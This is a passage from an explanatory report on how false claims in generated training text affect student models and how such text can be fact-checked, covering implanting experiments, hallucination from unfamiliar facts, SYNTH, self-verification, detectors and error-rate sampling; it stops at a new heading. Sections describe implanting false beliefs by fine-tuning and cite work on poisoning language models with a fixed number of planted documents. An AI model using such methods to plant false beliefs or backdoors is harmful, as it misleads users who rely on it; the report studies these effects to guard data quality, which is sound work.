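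Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't judge a document's credibility during training or do so without it affecting what they learn. Both explanations fit the training loss, which has no term for whether the student finds a sentence credible. In one variation, the team trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false description was true, then tested it without the instruction. This training didn't implant the facts at all, apparently because the model had learned to pretend only when told to.

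A developer therefore can't rely on the student to discount false text during training. The student's ability to recognise bad documents is useful only if the developer uses it to filter them out beforehand.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The implanted documents were consistent with one another, but ordinary corpora contain contradictions. In Krestnikov's main experiment with contradictory mathematics solutions, the largest model modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over solutions that followed a consistent false rule.

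He also varied how often the errors appeared. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the trained model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with 20% for a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text. The correct method had no such advantage when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The model preferred the false rule to the correct method in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

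The difference also appeared when the models had to solve problems themselves. A model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

Errors that look varied can still be predictable. In a later experiment, Krestnikov allowed about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and changed only the method of choosing among them. When the choice was random, the correct answer received about 55–57% of the probability in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. When the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, the correct answer's share fell to about 43–45%. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus, by a ratio of about 65 to 35 in one model. The other wrong answers received the remaining probability. Krestnikov can't tell whether these models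 had moved towards the false pattern or had only become less confident in the correct answer.

He found a similar result with real prose. He replaced the names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46–49% of comparisons, so they had no preference for the true version.

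Krestnikov has withdrawn a claim from an earlier version of the work that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative is more complicated. His evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of comparisons against a single false rule, but 79% when the corpus mixed two false rules. When he added up the probability of all the wrong solutions, the correct one's share was about 48% in both cases. The two false rules had split the same probability between them, so the correct solution was more likely to come first even though its share had not grown.

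### Why one generator's mistake can do more harm

That splitting of probability helps explain why scattered mistakes may do less harm than repeated ones. Suppose 100 pages give the year the Marlow Street bridge opened, and only 40 have the right one, 1931. If the other 60 come from careless writers whose mistakes are spread evenly over twelve years, each wrong year appears five times. A student that copies these frequencies gives 1931 a probability of 40% and each wrong year 5%, so its most likely answer is correct. If one generator wrote those 60 pages and always put 1937, the corpus has just as many errors, but the student gives 1937 a probability of 60%, so its most likely answer is wrong.

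Agreement between the pages can also make the mistake harder to find. Someone who compares them will see that 60 support 1937 and may take this as confirmation, although they all come from one source. A developer may also have asked for the pages in many formats. In the implanting experiments, both agreement and variety of format helped models learn false facts.

This doesn't apply to every generator error. A generator that hasn't learned when the bridge opened may give a different year on each page, so its mistakes are scattered much like those of careless writers. It repeats a mistake when it gives one wrong answer a high probability, or when the developer has it write one page and bases the others on that page. People also repeat each other's misconceptions, and language models learn those too. None of the experiments here compares the real mistakes of one generator with the real mistakes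 of many people at the same error rate, so the claim that a generator's mistakes do more harm is an inference.

### Can true text make a student less truthful?

True text can also teach a student to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions without consulting a source, and varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the new facts they learned.

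A likely reason is that the training examples don't show the student whether an answer is knowledge or a lucky guess. Suppose its earlier training text never mentioned the Marlow Street bridge, and the developer trains it to answer "1931" when asked for the opening date. The answer is true, but the student had no information to base it on. It may learn the date, and it may also learn to name a year whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar bridge.

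*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that supports this explanation. When asked unfamiliar questions, models gave answers resembling those they had been trained on for other unfamiliar questions. Other researchers found that newly learned answers became more probable in unrelated contexts. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that their trained models mentioned the implanted subject when answering questions only distantly related to it. For example, a general answer about how regulators assess medicines could mention Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

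*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a student does better when trained on true text written by people or on less accurate text that it wrote itself. The researchers used three assistant models with about 7 billion parameters each and three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The human text came from Wikipedia, and each model generated its own text by writing ten answers about every person, story or term in the training set.

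The team broke each text into *atomic claims*, single statements that a checker can judge on their own. It then selected claims in one of three ways:

- The *external filter* kept a claim if a separate model found that the Wikipedia text supported it.
- The *internal filter* used a simple classifier that read the student's internal activity and predicted whether the claim was true.
- The *random filter* kept claims without regard to truth.

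Another model joined the remaining claims back into prose. If no claims remained, the training example became a refusal to answer. The researchers kept the same number of claims in each version, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate. They then trained each student and asked it about new people, stories and terms. The table gives the percentage of claims in each student's biographies that Wikipedia supported.

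| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9 | 42.6 | None kept |
| Own text, random filter | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Filtered generated text produced more accurate students than unfiltered Wikipedia text in every case, although it contained more false claims. The internal filter also worked better than the external one for generated text, even though it let through more errors. (For Llama 2 on plots, the difference between the filters was only 0.1 points.)

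The researchers think this happens because Wikipedia contains many true claims that a small model doesn't know, and training on them may encourage it to make claims about subjects it knows little about. The internal filter removes many of these claims, and the claims that only it accepted were usually shorter and less detailed. Its advantage was generally greatest for people and topics that rarely appear in web text, as this explanation would predict.

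Training on true text sometimes made a model less accurate than it had been. After training on Wikipedia plot summaries, the share of Llama 2's claims about other plots that the checker accepted fell from 47.4% to 25.8%, and Gemma's fell from 28.7% to 21.4%. Mistral's rose from 13.6% to 34.4%. Some of the rejected claims may have been true, since a plot summary leaves a lot out. The team also trained on Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps, because it had ten generated answers for every Wikipedia text. If hallucination grows as a model learns unfamiliar facts, the extra training may account for part of the drops.

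Factual checks still matter despite these results. On biographies, replacing the random filter with the external one raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points. On medical terms, randomly filtered text helped two of the three models less than Wikipedia text did. Even the internal filter depended on outside information, because the team trained the filter's classifier on claims that the external checker had labelled. The best training text was familiar to the student and had been filtered to remove many false claims.

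After training on its own text with the internal filter, Mistral made far fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. Before training, its biographies contained an average of 63 claims, of which about 19 were supported. Afterward, they contained about 10 claims, of which 8 were supported, and the model declined to answer 29% of the time instead of 1%. Some of the gain in accuracy came just from writing less, since random filtering alone had raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%.

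This training keeps a student's answers closer to facts it has already learned. If it has learned nothing about a subject, the method can at best teach it to decline. Adding new facts is a different task, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use it. Their warning therefore applies most clearly to short question-and-answer training late in development. In pretraining, every fact is new to the model at first, so true but unfamiliar text can't be harmful in general.

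### What remains unmeasured in large models

The experiments with large models used very concentrated false text. Slocum and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but half of their usual training set supported one false fact. Krestnikov mixed true and false text from the start of training, but his largest model had about 3 billion parameters and his text was mostly formal mathematics. The three students in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* are small by current standards and were already pretrained.

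It is hard to know how these results apply to a false claim spread thinly through a huge corpus. DatologyAI's 8 trillion generated tokens would make about 16 billion documents of 500 tokens each. A mistake in one of every 1.6 million documents would occur 10,000 times. That many occurrences were enough to implant a plausible falsehood in a short, concentrated training run, but in pretraining those documents would be mixed in with billions of others, some of which might give the correct fact.

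The answer depends partly on whether the number of false documents matters more than their share of the training text. Krestnikov cites work by Souly and colleagues on *poisoning*, the deliberate planting of harmful text, in which a nearly constant number of planted documents was enough to affect language models of different sizes. If ordinary false claims work the same way, adding more true text on other subjects won't protect the student from them, and they could affect it even when the overall error rate is low. But they may work differently, because poisoned text, unlike accidental errors, is usually designed to have an effect.

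Researchers could test the effect of false statements directly by pretraining several large models on the same corpus with a known list of false claims added. The claims would appear at a different rate in each model's training text, some with the same error every time and others with varying errors. Researchers could then test the models on every claim, including through tasks that never mention it. They would also need to test the models on claims that weren't on the list, since training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate about other subjects.

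## How can the facts in generated text be checked?

Nobody knows how much harm a false claim does when it appears only rarely in a very large corpus, so developers have good reason to remove such claims before training. Judging each document as a whole is too coarse for this, because rejecting a generated article with thirty correct statements and one wrong date loses the correct statements, while accepting it keeps the error. Fact-checkers therefore usually split the text into atomic claims and judge each one separately.

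### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a generator writes this paragraph for the county history:

> The Marlow Street bridge opened to traffic in 1937. The three-span bridge replaced a wooden one that a flood had destroyed. Its engineer, Ada Finch, later designed the town's railway station. Many people consider it the finest bridge in the county.

The first step is to split the paragraph into claims, which gives seven here. Each claim must make sense on its own, so "its engineer" becomes "the engineer of the Marlow Street bridge".

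Next, the checker looks for a source for each claim. The developer has the county's register of bridges and an old newspaper report about the flood. The search has to find the right bridge. If the next town also has a Marlow Street, the checker could replace a true date with one from the wrong record.

The checker then compares each claim with what it found, gives it a label, and decides what to do with it.

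| Claim | Evidence found | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1937 | Register: opened 1931 | Contradicted | Repair |
| The bridge has three spans | Register: three spans | Supported | Keep |
| The bridge replaced a wooden one | Newspaper: plans to replace the wooden bridge on the same site | Supported | Keep |
| A flood destroyed the wooden bridge | Newspaper: flood swept the wooden bridge away | Supported | Keep |
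| Ada Finch was the bridge's engineer | Register: engineer Ada Finch | Supported | Keep |
| Ada Finch later designed the town's railway station | None | Undecided | Delete |
| Many people consider the bridge the finest in the county | None | Undecided | Delete |

"Undecided" doesn't mean false. Finch may well have designed the station, and the railway's archives might settle the question.

Finally, a model joins the remaining claims back into prose:

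> The Marlow Street bridge opened to traffic in 1931. Ada Finch engineered the three-span bridge, which replaced a wooden one that a flood had destroyed.

This version needs another check because the model that rewrites the text can add errors. For example, it might put the flood in 1931 as well.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also change its meaning. "The bridge is open to lorries except in winter" could become "the bridge is open to lorries", which is false for part of the year. A good split keeps such conditions attached. The labels also come from a verifier that makes mistakes, so the limits on imperfect checks apply here too.

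### What FActScore leaves out

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which turns claim-by-claim checking into a score for longer texts. *It's All Training* describes the score as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The first paragraph about the bridge has four supported claims out of seven, so it scores 57%.

Some researchers leave out the undecided claims and report

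precision = supported / (supported + contradicted)

By this measure, the same paragraph scores 4/5, or 80%. FActScore is the share of the text that the source supports, while precision counts only the claims that the source can confirm or contradict. A figure such as "80% factual" is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the name of the measure.

The corrected paragraph scores 100% on both. A text containing only the sentence "The Marlow Street bridge has three spans" would too, because neither score counts what a text leaves out. A generator can raise its score by writing less or sticking to safe, obvious statements. The Mistral model in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* became more accurate partly by making far fewer claims.

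Both scores also give every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose in a medical article lowers them as much as a wrong middle name. They measure agreement with the source, so if the register had the wrong opening year, a text that repeated it would lose no marks for it.

### How SYNTH ties its text to passages

*Grounding*, in which the generator writes from a given passage, makes claims easier to trace because the developer can compare each one with that passage. SYNTH, which the company Pleias and its academic partners described in September 2026, uses grounding on a large scale.

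Its 58,698 Wikipedia articles consist of 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors selected as especially important and 8,698 more on law, medicine and chemistry. The developers divided the top 10,000 of the 50,000 into sections and took only the opening summary of the other 40,000.

One model writes questions about each passage, using the passage 100 times with different settings, such as the difficulty, the language and the kind of reader who might ask. A second model then receives a question, its passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes some reasoning and an answer. Both models were trained for these tasks on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

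One setting controls whether the question has a straightforward answer. About 80% of questions do, 10% call for a negative answer, 5% are absurd and 5% are ambiguous. For the last three kinds, the answer should be a refusal, a correction or a hedge. For example, "Why did the Marlow Street bridge collapse in 1950?" would need a correction if the bridge never collapsed. Without such examples, a student model would be trained only on confident answers and would learn to answer every question confidently.

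The developers trained several students on SYNTH and tested them on 500 subjects from the seed articles. They asked the students "What do you know about…?", had DeepSeek-V3.2 split each answer into claims, and labelled the claims by comparing them with the source. The table shows some of the results. The last three models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their sizes count only the parameters in use.

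| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| SYNTH-trained, 0.6B | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| OLMoE, 1B | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 2.8B | 36.9% | 7.6% | 55.5% | 82.9% |
| SYNTH-trained, 1B | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |

The SYNTH-trained models had the highest share of supported claims, although they trained on far less text. The larger one trained on about 50 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of OLMoE's total. *It's All Training* also claims that they had the best precision in every size group, but both of the other mixture-of-experts models had slightly higher precision than the SYNTH-trained one, with differences within the margin of error.

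### Does grounding verify the text?

*It's All Training* argues that grounding rewards a student for stating "verified facts" and not just plausible ones. But grounding only gives a checker something to compare the text with, and the checker still has to make the comparison.

Models sometimes add unsupported claims to an answer even when told to keep to a source, as Kalai and Vempala noted. SYNTH's answering model also works from two similar passages, so it can mix up their facts. If one passage is about the Marlow Street bridge and the other about the Mill Lane bridge, the answer could give the Mill Lane date for Marlow Street, which would be false even though every word came from a source.

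The source passage can also be wrong. SYNTH reuses each passage 100 times, so many answers in different styles could repeat a mistaken date from an article's summary. Student models seem most likely to learn consistent errors like this.

The paper doesn't report an audit of the facts in SYNTH or describe a step that compares finished answers with their passages. It does criticise two earlier methods, EntiGraph and Active Reading, because they can add claims that aren't in the source or lack an explicit fact-checking step. The developers scored SYNTH with a model that rates documents for qualities such as educational value, reasoning and safety. A second model rated the educational value of 100 documents each from SYNTH and five other corpora. An article with the wrong date could still score well on all of these ratings.

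The arithmetic exercises are an exception. The developers changed the numbers in existing problems and recalculated the answers. Recalculation is an exact check if the formula is right.

The test on 500 subjects measures what the students learned, so it is only indirect evidence about the corpus. It also checks claims against Wikipedia, the source of the corpus, so a student that repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes gets credit for a supported claim. High precision therefore shows that the student reproduces Wikipedia faithfully.

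The choice of source also helps the SYNTH-trained students. According to an appendix, claims about these 500 subjects were checked against the seed passages, which for most articles contain only the opening summary. If OLMoE correctly states a fact that appears only later in the article, the claim counts as undecided. A student trained on the summary is more likely to make claims that the summary can confirm. This may explain part of the SYNTH models' lead in supported claims, since their precision was no better than that of the other two mixtures of experts.

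The developers then tested the larger SYNTH-trained model on 600 subjects outside its seed articles. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the seeds. When it did answer, its precision was 62%, down from 82% for seed subjects. OLMoE, which was trained on much more of the web, kept a precision of 81%. On the 302 subjects whose titles never appeared in SYNTH, the SYNTH-trained model declined 74% of the time, and its remaining answers had a precision of 55%.

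So the refusals in the corpus had a real effect, but the student still gave many wrong answers about unfamiliar subjects. Refusals also need to be scored separately. When a model writes that it has no information about a subject, the splitting step turns this into claims about the model's own knowledge, which the judge often marks as supported. Precision was 87% among responses that declined to answer. If the developers had pooled all 600 responses, they would have reported 77% and hidden the 62% precision among responses that did answer.

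Precision also doesn't measure how many claims a model makes. OLMoE made 10,581 supported claims about the 600 subjects in the answers it attempted, while the SYNTH-trained model made 960.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Many developers don't have a source passage for every claim, so they ask a model to judge the text from memory. This may help even when the same model wrote the text, because Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can often recognise a fact they can't yet state.

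Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a plant or drug that cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They then trained eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. At every pass through the data, they asked each model to state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version of it. All eight models could tell true from false versions before they could state the answer. The training loss did not show when this happened.

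After further training on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to state the invented ones but could still recognise many of them. A later version of a generator may therefore be able to check some facts that it can no longer state correctly.

To test whether this holds for large commercial models, the team asked them about stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These differ in how much people write about them. For basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the correct final score half the time. When the team proposed a score and asked if it was right, the model accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

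Suppose this model writes the results of 1,000 games and gets 500 right, then checks its own work. With the same acceptance rates, it would keep 400 correct results and 60 wrong ones, so the text would go from 50% to 87% correct without outside help. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the model already contained the information, but its first answers didn't include all of it.

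The real gain would probably be smaller, because the false scores in the test were ones the team had altered. A model's own mistakes are answers to which it gave a high enough probability to generate them, so it may be less likely to reject them. If it accepted half of its mistakes, it would keep 250 of them, and only 62% of the results it kept would be correct. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether a model can improve its text by choosing among its own drafts.

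Self-checking also can't help with facts the model has hardly seen. For events with too little coverage, the models could neither state nor recognise the answer, and they never learned to do both well for the lottery numbers. This is a serious limit for synthetic data, since rare facts are the ones a generator most often has to guess.

A cheaper model may be a poor replacement for the original as judge. Smaller versions of the commercial models kept much of the ability to accept true statements but lost more of the ability to reject false ones. GPT-5.4 Nano declined most questions about the less covered subjects but was less cautious when asked to verify an answer. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve verification overall. Using a second company's model as judge also has limits. Even on stock prices, where OpenAI's and Google's models were each right more than 90% of the time,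 they were wrong together over twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

The uncertainty a model expresses can still help a developer decide what to check first. SYNTH's reasoning includes symbols that mark a statement as certain or uncertain, and models trained on it learned to write them. In the SYNTH-trained mixture of experts, about 50% of claims were supported when the "certain" symbols outnumbered the "uncertain" ones, and 41% when the reverse was true. The difference was similar or smaller in the two medium-sized models, and the smallest model's symbols did not predict accuracy.

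### Judging with a reference

If a source is available, the judge should see it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a model continue 200 passages of web text and asked three other models whether the continuations contained hallucinations. They tried five wordings of the instructions with the original continuation as a reference and four without it, and the judges did better with the reference.

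This evidence is modest because the team picked GPT-4o as the best judge after inspecting the verdicts by hand, then treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct when comparing the other two. Any mistakes GPT-4o made would therefore count against a judge that disagreed with it.

The reference was also imperfect. The judge was instructed to assume that the original text was accurate, though it came from the web. A continuation can also make claims that the original doesn't cover. If the original text describes the bridge's steelwork and the generated text gives its opening date, the judge can't check the date against the reference and relies on its own knowledge.

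The final instructions were also lenient. Only clearly false, impossible or self-contradictory statements counted as definite hallucinations, and a judge could excuse plausible additions as creative. This is sensible for fiction, but a judge would probably also accept a plausible but wrong year for an obscure bridge.

Despite these weaknesses, the judge was useful in training. Tan's team had a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 continuations of each passage. The judge, now GPT-OSS-120B, scored each one for factuality using the original text as a reference, and the team added a score for general quality. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring continuation to the lowest-scoring one. Its average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, while the same model trained in the ordinary way reached 44.0.

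GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of those tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. But TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has two multiple-choice versions with fixed answers, which can be scored without a judge. Scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other, smaller gains than on the judged tests.

### Training on the steps of a check

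A developer can also include the checking in the training text, so that the student learns to check its own answers. But an example of catching a mistake has to contain the mistake, and the student would learn that too. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues tried did little to prevent this when the falsehood was plausible.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, proposed a method called VeriFY to get around this. Suppose the question is which country hosted the 1930 football World Cup. A training example could look like this:

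1. The model gives a first answer, Brazil, which is wrong.
2. A more capable model writes a question that tests this answer, such as when Brazil first hosted the World Cup.
3. The model answers the new question, without seeing its first answer, and says 1950.
4. With this in view, it answers the original question again and says Uruguay.
5. A judge compares the two answers to the original question. They disagree, so the example ends with the model declining to answer.

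The team then *masks* the wrong answer by leaving "Brazil" out of the training loss. The word stays in the text, so the student can learn how to respond to it without being trained to write it.

The table shows how six models did on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers followed by the percentage of wrong ones. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

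| Model | Before training | Trained without masking | Trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 46.6 / 11.0 | 50.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 / 21.4 | 60.5 / 14.9 | 62.3 / 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 59.3 / 8.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 73.8 / 10.4 | 75.0 / 10.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 70.5 / 6.6 | 74.3 / 9.7 |

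Training on the checks greatly reduced wrong answers in most models, but it also removed some correct ones. Masking kept more correct answers in all six models, but reduced wrong answers only in the two Llama models. The other four gave more wrong answers with masking because they declined to answer less often. If masking helped mainly by stopping students from learning false answers, we would expect it to reduce wrong answers in those four as well.

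The method also needs outside information. The team used TriviaQA's reference answers to decide which first and second answers to mask, and two judge models to assess the answers to the test questions. It discarded every example in which the model gave a wrong answer and then stuck to it. The students' training data therefore included many mistakes that a second question exposes, but none that the model repeats. If a generator always gives 1937 as the bridge's opening year, asking again in other words won't reveal the error.

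### Claims that no source settles

In the test on 500 Wikipedia subjects, at least 43% of each model's claims were undecided, far more than were contradicted. How a developer handles undecided claims can therefore affect a corpus more than how it handles contradicted ones. Keeping every undecided claim trains the student on guesses, but deleting them all also removes true statements, most often on subjects that few people have written about.

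#### Recent events

For recent events, a good source may not exist yet, or the checker may have an outdated one. A judge working from memory may also accept outdated answers. *The Future of Facts* trained models on invented facts, then on versions of those facts with new answers. The models began to state the new answers, but when asked to verify the old ones, they often accepted those too. The new text did not include the information that the old answers no longer held, and real news often omits this as well.

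Commercial models showed traces of the same effect when tested on the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model used to check facts could therefore accept outdated ones, such as last year's prime minister or last month's interest rate.

Claims about things that change are easier to check if they include a date. "The Marlow Street bridge is closed" can be true one week and false the next, but the truth of "The Marlow Street bridge was closed on 3 March 2026" doesn't change. The checker then needs a source that covers that date. If it has only an older source, it should label the claim undecided, even if that source seems to contradict it. This caution is worthwhile because Slocum and colleagues found that invented events from after the end of a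 model's training data were the easiest falsehoods to implant.

#### Disputed matters

When good sources disagree, a checker that consults only one of them will label claims from the others as contradicted. Suppose one newspaper reported 12 deaths in a flood and another reported 20. Neither number is safe to state as fact, but anyone with both papers can check the claim "The *Gazette* reported 12 deaths and the *Herald* reported 20."

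This works for disputes among historians or scientists too, as long as the text says who holds which view. Such text doesn't settle who is right, and it can mislead if it gives one eccentric as much space as a whole profession. How widely experts hold a view is a separate claim that needs its own source. Counting the pages that repeat a view doesn't show how widely experts hold it, since many of those pages may have copied it from the same place.

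#### Medicine and other specialist fields

In some technical fields, claims can be checked against a single authoritative document. SYNTH's student model with 600 million parameters was trained further on generated text about telecommunications, based on Wikipedia articles and the official standards for mobile networks. The share of its claims that those standards supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. More than 60% still had no support in the standards, so the student's text would need checking before it was used to train another model.

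Medicine rarely has a single document of this kind. Guidelines differ between countries and change as new trials appear, and many medical claims hold only for certain patients. "This drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" becomes dangerous if the splitting step shortens it to "this drug is safe". A checker should keep the patient type, dose and guideline date in the claim. SYNTH includes extra Wikipedia articles on medicine, but agreement with an encyclopedia is weak evidence for a treatment recommendation, and a model judge may have learned the same outdated advice as the generator. Claims that could affect a patient's treatment should go to a specialist with access to current guidelines.

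Some questions lack the information needed to answer them, such as a request for a dose that omits the patient's age. Tan and colleagues found that training can help a model detect this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and then estimate the probability that its answer was right, and they rewarded estimates that matched the outcome. Every training problem had an answer. Yet when the team asked how many more trees had died in a storm than had survived, without giving the number of trees, the model answered "9" and estimated only a 0.1 probability that this was right.

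The model's estimates also got better at separating correct answers from wrong or impossible ones on several kinds of questions outside mathematics, including medical ones. The model was still much better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. A high estimate is therefore not enough to accept a medical claim, though a low one is a good reason to send it to a specialist.

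## How can one judge whether a given body of generated text is fit for training?

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a small student model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It has a corpus of 200,000 questions and answers, which together make about a million factual claims, and it has to decide whether to train the student on all of the corpus, part of it or none. The pharmacy, the corpus and the figures about them are invented, but the named studies are real.

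### Where did the text come from?

A generator wrote 160,000 of the answers, using the official leaflets of 2,000 medicines. For these answers, the pharmacy knows the generator's name and version, the prompts, and the leaflet behind each answer, so it can trace a wrong dose to its cause and find every answer that relies on an outdated leaflet. The pharmacy bought the other 40,000 answers from a supplier, who says that pharmacists wrote them but has no drafts or names to support this.

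If a model wrote the bought answers, nobody can trace their claims to a source. If the same model also wrote the leaflet-based answers, agreement between the two sets would be weak evidence that either is right. The bought answers would also be unsuitable as test cases, because the test has to show how the student handles real questions.

Current detectors recognise text that a model wrote from scratch very well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each found about 97% of the fully generated texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One author works for Pangram's developer. In a smaller sample, the best general models recognised only about 80% of the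 texts that a person had written and a model had then rewritten or polished, though some of those edits were very light.

Finding out which model wrote a text is harder. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers' models.

Rewritten text is a particular concern because a supplier could easily have a model rework old answers. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. Pangram 3.3.2, an earlier version of the detector, flagged 1 of 5,000 original abstracts but labelled 45.2% of the rewritten health-science abstracts as fully human. Across all subjects, it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's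 Muse-Glimmer.

Suppose this detector flags 15% of the bought answers. Because it almost never flags human text, the pharmacy can estimate the generated share by dividing 15% by the share of generated text that the detector catches. The miss rate for health science gives an estimate of about 27%, but the estimate ranges from 16% with the lowest miss rate to 74% with the highest. The pharmacy can't narrow this range without knowing which model to suspect.

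A second detector may not resolve whether a text is AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles. The two agreed on 88.2% of them, and most of the disagreements were articles that only Pangram had flagged. Counting uncertain verdicts as positive makes false alarms more common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, and its false alarm rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence labels counted as positive.

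False alarms can also be more common on real text than on a benchmark. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector to flag 1% of the human-written text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when hardly any pages were model-generated. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, probably because of their page templates. Answers about medicines also share many stock phrases, so the pharmacy should first try a detector on answers its own staff wrote before 2022.

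Screening a whole corpus at once can also flag clean text by mistake. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on vocabulary variety, rare phrases and how much several small models differ in predicting the text. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the score flagged 21% of it in the style of clinical notes. The rate fell to 4.4% when the team set the threshold on a separate set of clean documents. These tests were very small, and the clinical text came from templates.

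None of these tools checks whether an answer is true, and pharmacists make mistakes too. The pharmacy therefore treats the bought answers as text of unknown origin and judges them separately from the leaflet-based ones.

It also removes near-duplicates, which make a corpus look larger than it is and can put the same question in both the training and the test set. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) dropped 65,256 examples in this step, more than half of Glaive, a corpus used to train models to use software tools. We assume that the pharmacy's 200,000 answers are those left after this step.

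### How many claims are false?

The pharmacy splits the leaflet-based answers into about 800,000 atomic claims, draws 300 at random, and has a pharmacist check each against the current leaflet. The pharmacist finds no errors.

This doesn't mean that there are none in the rest. If a share p of all the claims is false, the chance that 300 independent draws are all true is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this bound. At that rate, the leaflet-based part could still contain up to about 8,000 false claims, and a corpus with a billion claims could contain up to 10 million. The same caution applies to tests of detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of zero for two detectors on 200 human texts, but the true rate could be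 up to 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that the pharmacy draws each claim separately. Drawing 60 answers and checking all five claims in each would be quicker, but errors tend to cluster. If the generator confused two medicines, every claim in the answer might be wrong. In the extreme case, the claims in an answer are either all true or all false, and the pharmacist learns no more from checking all five than from checking one. The sample then counts as only 60 draws, and the upper bound rises to about 5%.

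Most cases fall between these extremes. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same answer, a common approximation is

effective sample size = number of claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 claims are equivalent to 100 independent ones, so the upper bound is about 3%.

Drawing claims separately keeps the overall bound valid, but the sample can still miss a cluster of errors. Suppose the generator misread the leaflets of 10 of the 2,000 medicines, and every claim about those 10 is wrong. If each medicine has the same number of claims, the wrong claims make up 0.5% of the total, and a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The pharmacy should take extra samples from the parts where a cluster of errors would do the most harm, such as children's doses.

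### Correcting for an imperfect judge

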